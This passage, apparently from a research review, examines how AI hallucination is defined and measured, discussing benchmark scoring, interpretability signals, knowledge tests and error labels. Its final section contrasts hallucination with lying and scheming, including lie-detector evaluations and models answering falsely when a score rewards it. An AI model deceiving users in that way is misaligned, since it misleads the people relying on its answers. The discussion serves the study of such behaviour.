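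*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, finds no statistical reason for pretraining to produce made-up references or wrong sums, two of the most common examples of hallucination. Most publications appear many times in training text, because authors list them on their websites and several indexes include them, and arithmetic follows rules that a model could learn. The paper also finds no statistical reason for a model to contradict a supplied document, since a system could check its output against the document.

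The paper makes an exception for very recent publications, and models make up more references when users ask for recent work. But the models tested in *GhostCite* also invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000, even though publications from that year should have had plenty of time to appear more than once. The paper suggests that limited capacity may also be a cause, because a model has to store much more than titles.

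### Letters, mismatched pronouns and guesses

The 2025 theory covers these other errors by allowing a model to misjudge statements for different reasons, such as being poorly suited to the task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't distinguish the sentences and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

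The paper explains DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in a similar way. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, reliably answers such questions correctly by spelling out the word and checking each letter. Assuming the two models had similar training data, V3 fails because of how it handles the task, not because it lacks information.

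Errors can also have other causes. An unusual question, such as one that compares a pound of feathers with a pound of lead, can mislead a model. Some problems, such as breaking a code, may need more computation than any computer can perform. Models can also repeat errors from their training text, but the main theorem does not cover this cause because it assumes error-free text.

According to the theory, models guess after further training because tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

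Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t at 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −0.99. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two points, but its formula gives three.)

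Ordinary grading gives a lucky guess the same point as a remembered fact, so training for a high score rewards guessing. This explains why lucky guesses and false answers should persist together, a connection that a theory of false outputs alone would leave out.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory is a good reply to the objection that a class of outputs can't support any general explanation. It only requires dividing strings into valid ones and errors, and almost any division will do. The theorem applies to whatever researchers count as errors, whether or not that includes wrong sums.

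Statements about a stranger's birthday, letter counts and sentences with mismatched pronouns all raise the rate of misjudged statements, but for different reasons. The inequality relates that rate to the rate of errors in the output regardless of the reasons, so it explains why errors must occur without identifying a common cause.

The theory also can't explain particular errors. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave the three wrong dates it did for Kalai's birthday rather than any of the other 361 wrong dates, or why a model abstains about one unfamiliar person and invents a birthday for another. It deliberately ignores the model's design, so answering these questions requires evidence from inside the model.

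### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that show whether a model recognizes what a question is about. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler signals, to find those that separated known items from unknown ones.

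Some signals worked across all four subjects. One responded to known items such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to unrecognized ones such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers strengthened the signal for unknown items, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items and could even decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. When they strengthened the signal for known items, the model described Wilson Brown, a made-up athlete, as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. Overall, however, strengthening the signal for known items reduced refusals only slightly.

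The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations found a similar arrangement. Signals associated with declining to answer are active by default in a conversation, and signals for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes and declines to answer when asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the signals for familiar names, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

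This arrangement explains one wrong citation. The user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the signals for familiar names, and suppressing those signals strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper. The model apparently recognized Karpathy but couldn't recall one of his papers. The title was a plausible guess because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning.

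Both accounts are incomplete. Activating the signals for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues say their work covers only "an important subset" of hallucinations, those that occur when a model lacks the information a question requires. Although they were studying internal causes, they still had to start by sorting items according to the model's right and wrong answers, and they accept that this sorting could be wrong because a model might guess some facts about an unknown item.

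### Do errors in different subjects share neurons?

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether signs of hallucination carry over from one subject to another. Earlier work had found a group of neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those examined, whose activity predicted when a model would answer general-knowledge questions wrongly. Vaddi and Vaddi trained similar hallucination detectors on six subjects in five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged 0.783 on their own subject and 0.563 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi concluded that hallucination "is not a single mechanism".

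Detectors carried over fairly well between law and science, scoring about 0.7, perhaps because both subjects involve applying rules to cases. But one detector trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means that the activity that signaled wrong answers about code tended to accompany right answers to moral questions.

But the conclusion depends heavily on what the study counts as a hallucination. It counts every wrong answer, including misjudging whether a financial sentence is positive and failing to spot a security flaw in code. Most researchers would not call these errors hallucinations or expect them to have the same cause as a wrong trivia answer. The variety in the data is therefore partly a result of the broad definition.

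The neurons are also hard to interpret. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same subject with a different random starting point, the average overlap between the chosen sets of neurons was only 0.467, where 1 would mean identical sets. Different sets of neurons can therefore reflect the same signal. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so the neurons seem to indicate wrong answers without causing them. The study gives good reason not to rely on a detector outside the subject it was trained on, but much weaker evidence about how many mechanisms exist.

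### Made-up citations and wrong sums

The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a more direct comparison because it covers addition as well as citations. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the total, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the user asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, instead of the two paths the researchers observed.

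If the same model answered that 45 and 15 make 70, the last digit would be right and the error would presumably come from its estimate of the sum's size. Such an error has little in common with recognizing Karpathy's name but failing to recall his papers. The researchers traced a correct sum, so this explanation of a wrong one is only an inference.

The two kinds of error also overlap, because a wrong year in a citation can be an addition error. The signal for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the signal with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

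This makes it unlikely that "made-up citation" and "wrong sum" each name a single mechanism. A false reference may combine a misremembered author, a guessed title and a miscalculated year, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a probe for errors in one field of a reference does poorly on the others. Both kinds of error may still involve a failure to abstain. The model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport but gave a cosine that it had not calculated. An explanation of why a model answers instead of abstaining could apply to both citations and sums, even if the explanation of how it chose the wrong words or digits differs.

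### Defining a symptom before its causes

Defenders of definitions based on output can reply that medicine often defines a symptom before anyone knows its causes. Doctors could recognize a fever long before they knew about bacteria and viruses, and they could hardly have studied what caused fevers without some agreement about who had one. Müller and colleagues note that clinicians assess human hallucinations by features such as intensity, frequency and effect on the patient, none of which requires a theory of the cause.

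The reply is right that researchers have to sort a model's outputs before they can look for causes. Ferrando and colleagues had to sort the model's answers before they could find signals for known and unknown items, and anyone who trains a detector on internal activity has to do the same. A class of outputs can be a good place to start looking for causes even if those outputs turn out to have several different ones.

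Researchers need to distinguish false outputs by cause, as doctors did with high temperatures. In a fever, the body raises its own target temperature, while in heatstroke it can't shed heat fast enough, so drugs that bring down a fever don't treat heatstroke. Once doctors understood the difference, they kept using thermometers but stopped treating every high reading as the same condition. Researchers can likewise keep counting false outputs without assuming that a remedy for invented birthdays will also correct wrong sums.

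The comparison is imperfect because two nurses with good thermometers will get nearly the same reading, while the chatbot that answered questions about the town leaflet had a hallucination rate of 9% to 32%, depending on the definition. Researchers who use different definitions may therefore be looking for the causes of different things.

A lucky guess is like an infection without a fever, because the model has guessed but its answer isn't false. Someone who wants to know how many users a chatbot misled can ignore lucky guesses, since a correct guess misleads nobody about the fact in question. But if a developer trains a model to stop guessing and tests it on true-or-false questions, about half of the remaining guesses will be correct. A developer who counts only false answers will miss these and think the model guesses about half as often as it does.

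## Definitions based on the model's confidence and knowledge

A single false answer doesn't show whether the model guessed, so some researchers also look at how the model words its answer and what it answers when asked again. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim and colleagues use both to define hallucination. They count only confident errors as hallucinations and divide them by whether any rewording of the question produces the right answer.

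### Confident errors and repeated questions

Kim and colleagues treat a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Abstentions and hedged answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." therefore count as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. Many definitions instead require only that a hallucination be plausible, but today's models write so fluently that nearly every output would meet that requirement. Readers also have less reason to check a false answer that comes without a warning.

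If a model gets a question wrong, the researchers ask it again in other ways. They reword the question without adding hints, change the instructions (for example, by requesting only a name or date), and change the decoding settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each token. The answers determine the label:

- If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.
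- If no attempt produces the right answer but at least one expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty.
- If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to name the national animal of Greenland, and it correctly answered "Polar bear". When they added an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". The table shows how the rules apply to some possible sets of answers to this question.

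| Original prompt | Reworded question | Prompt that invites "I don't know" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic fox | Polar bear | Arctic fox | Semantic illusion |
| Arctic fox | Walrus | Musk ox | Confabulation |
| Arctic fox | Walrus | I don't know | Expressed uncertainty |
| I don't know | Polar bear | Polar bear | Semantic illusion |
| Polar bear | Arctic fox | Arctic fox | Not a hallucination |

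The label for Llama's actual answers depends on which prompt counts as the original. If the original is the prompt with the instruction to be truthful, "Arctic fox" is a semantic illusion. If it is the plain prompt, the original answer is right and the question doesn't count as a hallucination, even though the model's behavior is the same.

The rules also label questions rather than individual answers, which produces some odd results. If a model confidently gives the wrong answer "Arctic fox", it has made the kind of error the definition is meant to cover, but the error doesn't count as a hallucination if, under another instruction, the model says it doesn't know. A model that first answers "I don't know" and then answers a reworded version of the question correctly has a semantic illusion under the formal rule, even if it never stated anything false.

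### Abstentions and hedged answers

Counting expressions of uncertainty separately from errors can change a hallucination rate considerably. For the chatbot that answered questions about the town leaflet, the rate is 30% if abstentions count as hallucinations and 20% if they don't.

Some researchers count abstentions as hallucinations, at least in principle. Simhi and colleagues treat any answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination, even though one of their prompts tells the model not to include information it is unsure about. A model that followed this instruction by declining to answer would count as hallucinating under their definition. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the related complaint that the usual tests don't distinguish confident wrong answers from wrong answers given with suitable uncertainty.

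Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also define hallucination as confident error, but their argument starts with the drawback of abstaining. A model could avoid false answers by abstaining whenever it is unsure, but it would also withhold many correct ones, because its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. In their simulation, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. They would rather the model hedge its uncertain answers than withhold them. They call an error with a suitable hedge a hypothesis and an error without one a hallucination.

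Yona and colleagues are stricter than Kim and colleagues about what makes a hedge suitable. If the leaflet chatbot began every answer with "I'm not sure, but", its hallucination rate would be zero under Kim and colleagues' rule, but users still wouldn't know which answers to check. Yona and colleagues require the wording to match the model's intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so by this standard it should have hedged all of them. The version of Llama 3 that kept choosing tetracycline for a pregnant patient was consistent, so its confident answer was an "honest mistake". Yona and colleagues still call such errors hallucinations, but they think only more knowledge can prevent them.

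The stricter rule is more useful to readers, but it takes more work to apply because an evaluator has to ask the model each question several times. Users may dislike constant hedging, but Yona and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't require it, because a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without qualifying everything around it.

### What researchers define and what they measure

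Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% defined hallucination as confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as unfaithful output and 4% as inconsistent output. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors before telling them about the new labels. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did. Nineteen chose the difference between lacking knowledge and misapplying it as an important way to categorize hallucinations.

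The survey is small, and the audit's four categories don't fit every paper. For example, the audit lists HalluLens under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues built that benchmark on the view that a factual error isn't necessarily a hallucination. But the gap between what the surveyed researchers recommend and what they do is too large for a few such cases to explain.

### An experiment with 14 methods

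Kim and colleagues then tested whether their labels matter in practice. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They gave the methods only the original questions. They labeled the errors twice, first using only instructions that asked for an answer, then adding one that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

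The first number in each table cell is without the invitation and the second is with it. The last two columns cover only methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

| Label | Share of errors | Mean hallucination score (0 to 1) | Flagged errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% / 4% | 0.54 / 0.42 | 3.9% / 2.2% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% / 64% | 0.43 / 0.42 | 29.5% / 30.4% |
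| Expressed uncertainty | 2% / 32% | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.0% / 0.4% |

Inviting the models to abstain cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors, which suggests that these models often give a confident wrong answer when they could have abstained. But the extra instruction didn't change their answers to the original questions. The share of errors classified as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68% because the researchers had tried one more way of asking.

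This relabeling weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. The methods gave their highest hallucination scores to questions labeled as expressed uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because expressed uncertainty isn't hallucination. But at least 30 of the 32 percentage points in that category come from questions that counted as confabulations before the invitation. The model had answered the original questions confidently and wrongly, so a method that flagged those answers was right. The scores also varied widely between methods.

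The results on correction are more convincing. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, more than any other group, though they also did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside information helps only if it contains the fact the model lacks. A developer could therefore save money by rewording a question before paying for a document search. Of the audited papers, 15% concluded that errors required outside knowledge, and most of those papers had never tested whether rewording the question would fix the errors.

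### Do the labels measure knowledge?

The rules count one right answer as evidence that the model can reach the relevant knowledge, however many attempts it takes. So trying more variants can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the rate of confabulation as an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the knowledge.

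Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem, because they make a model seem to know things it doesn't. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the general point about tests of reasoning: if a model has any chance of being right, it will eventually succeed given enough attempts. Suppose a model picks a birthday at random each time. In 10 independent attempts, it has about a 3% chance of getting the date right at least once. The full experiment combined 30 rewordings with three instructions and five decoding settings, which makes 450 attempts. The chance is then

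1 − (364/365)^450 ≈ 0.71

Most of these birthdays would count as semantic illusions, although the model knows none of them.

In the actual experiment, the models seldom answered semantic-illusion questions correctly. For the median question, Gemma answered 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama answered 13%. These rates are far higher than a model would get by guessing birthdays at random, but a model choosing at random among six plausible answers would be right about 17% of the time.

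Kim and colleagues present evidence that the labels are stable. Ten rewordings give nearly the same labels as 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8), and Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time across decoding settings, even though its exact wording matched only 34% of the time. However, stable labels can still be wrong about what a model knows. The researchers also found that the rewordings didn't make the right answer more probable on average, which is good evidence that they contained no hints, but a model can still guess correctly without a hint.

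Kim and colleagues' remaining evidence is the difference in how often methods corrected the two types of error. One might object that confabulations are defined as errors that persist when the question is reworded, so methods that reword the question can't fix them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the variants used for labeling, and that the difference also appears with methods that don't reword anything.

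This only partly answers the charge of circularity. A method that merely replaced each wrong answer with a fresh guess would sometimes correct errors on questions the model had guessed right before, but seldom on questions it had missed in every attempt. The 30% correction rate is higher than the median shares of 17% and 13%, which suggests the methods do more than guess again, but a few easy questions could raise the average. The labels are therefore useful for predicting which errors a simple remedy might fix, but they are weaker evidence of what a model knows.

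### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Other researchers use a stricter test for knowledge. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes despite having it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) then found that a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it has the right one. *HACK* combines the distinctions based on knowledge and certainty. Certainty here is a score calculated from the model, not the wording of its answer, so a model with a low score can still sound confident.

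*HACK* counts a model as knowing an answer only if it gives that answer in all six attempts, and as not knowing it if it fails in all six. It excludes the few questions in between. By this standard, the three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, knew about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers. The researchers then changed the prompt, for example by demanding accuracy, writing as a hesitant user, or describing a test that a weak student only needs to pass. With these prompts, the models got 4–14% of the known answers wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. The question about Greenland's national animal was among these errors.

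Simhi and colleagues checked the division using steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with its correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% on unknown ones. This supports the division on average, although most errors of both kinds remained.

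Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer may also have more in common with each other than false answers in general do. In *HACK*, detectors trained on Llama's internal activity under one type of prompt worked almost as well under the others, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors of wrong answers often failed on a new subject. But the prompts in *HACK* all led to similar trivia questions, which makes it easier for a detector to work across them.

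Researchers also disagree about when an answer counts as knowledge. The table adds four tests, from three other papers, to the two already described.

| Work | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Give the right answer at least once under any tested condition |
| *HACK* | Give the right answer six times out of six |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, stored | Usually give the right answer after reading the text that leads up to the fact |
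| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, known | Usually give the right answer to each of four differently worded questions |
| *Inside-Out* | Rank right answers above wrong ones |
| *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* | Answer correctly when asked about the fact by itself |

The choice matters for borderline questions. If a model answers a question correctly a sixth of the time, Kim and colleagues will probably label its error a semantic illusion, but the model has almost no chance of answering correctly six times in a row.

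In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish between storing a fact and being able to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage that precedes the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked questions in both directions without the passage, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

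GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both since overtaken, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. For widely published facts, improving the models' recall may therefore help more than teaching them new facts. The result is less relevant to facts such as a stranger's birthday, which is unlikely to be in Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues separately categorize facts that a model gets right after reasoning despite failing the storage test, because the model may have made an educated guess.

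Repeated failure doesn't prove ignorance either. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times. They also trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues would label such errors confabulations if the model never expressed uncertainty. This fits their description of confabulation, which covers knowledge that is absent or inaccessible, but a developer can't tell from the label which of the two applies.

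### Mistakes about known facts during reasoning

A long chain of reasoning can also lead a model to get a fact wrong that it would get right if asked about it separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, call this a context-sensitive factual hallucination. They gave 2,500 problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, and had a larger model find the first step that caused each wrong solution. If the step contradicted the problem or the earlier reasoning, they labeled it a context conflict. Otherwise, the larger model turned the step into a separate question for the small model. They labeled the original error context-sensitive if the small model answered correctly, and a knowledge gap if it didn't.

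The small model solved 66.3% of the problems. It failed on 22.8% because of context-sensitive errors, 7.1% because of context conflicts and 3.8% because of knowledge gaps. Nearly 70% of the wrong solutions were context-sensitive errors. That share fell to about 59% when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different model as judge, but context-sensitive errors were still the largest category.

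One of their examples, from a related model, asks for the proper divisors of 220 (the smaller numbers that divide it exactly). The model lists all eleven correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. Calling this an error about a known fact uses the word "fact" loosely, because the model may not have stored the sum. A correct answer to the separate question would show only that the model can do the addition at least once. The test therefore covers errors a model makes despite being able to get the answer right, as well as errors it makes despite knowing the answer, so it includes arithmetic mistakes that some researchers don't count as hallucinations.

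Adding irrelevant information to grade-school problems cut the same model's accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1%, which is further evidence that surrounding text causes such errors. Hu and colleagues also trained the model to favor reasoning steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. This training required no outside facts, yet context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of problems, while knowledge gaps fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%. We would expect this if the model already had what it needed to avoid the context-sensitive errors. The evidence comes mainly from small models and mathematics problems, so the proportions may be very different for larger models or other tasks.

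### Hallucination and lying

A definition that mentions knowledge can begin to separate hallucination from lying, commonly defined as stating something one believes to be false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same sentence for three different reasons. It may lack accurate information and produce a likely-sounding claim. It may have access to contrary evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false claim serves.

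Knowing whether a model has the right answer separates the uninformed model from the other two, but it isn't enough to identify a lie. Llama could name the polar bear and still answered "Arctic fox", and nothing suggests it was trying to mislead anyone. *HACK* describes such errors as "dishonest", which is misleading if dishonesty implies a purpose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues require evidence of three things for what they call strategic deception: that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the false output for that reason.

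Role-play complicates the idea of a model's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas whose views conflict with established facts. A model told only that it was a staunch conspiracy theorist answered that the government had faked the Moon landing, but with its usual assistant prompt it answered that the landing was real. The researchers treat an answer as the model's default belief if the model gives it consistently across five samples with the assistant prompt. Their dataset of 8,916 responses pairs true answers from the assistant with false ones from the personas.

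This is good evidence that models will state things that contradict what they otherwise present as true. Von Klinski and colleagues call these statements lies because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it, but they accept that role-play isn't clearly deception. An actor who plays a conspiracy theorist isn't lying to the audience, and a user who requested the persona knows what to expect. The case is different if the model slips into a persona without the user knowing.

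A model's internal activity might show that it represents its own statement as false. The researchers tested eight existing detectors that look for this. Many failed, particularly when true and false answers both appeared under the same persona prompt, so the detectors could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Further tests showed that many of the detectors were responding to something other than truth. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. Detectors that track whether an answer follows instructions, rather than whether it is true, label both incorrectly. All eight detectors failed at least one of three such tests, but a new one, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed them all.

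Shi, Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether false statements change with the incentive to make them. If Llama names the Arctic fox only under certain wordings, regardless of the incentive, it is probably making a mistake. If a model gives wrong answers only when they serve its goal, lying becomes a better explanation. Even then, an experiment has to separate the incentive from other cues. Another test by von Klinski and colleagues gives the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by several examples of questions answered wrongly. The model becomes more likely to answer the next question wrongly, but it may be pursuing the score or just continuing the pattern in the examples.
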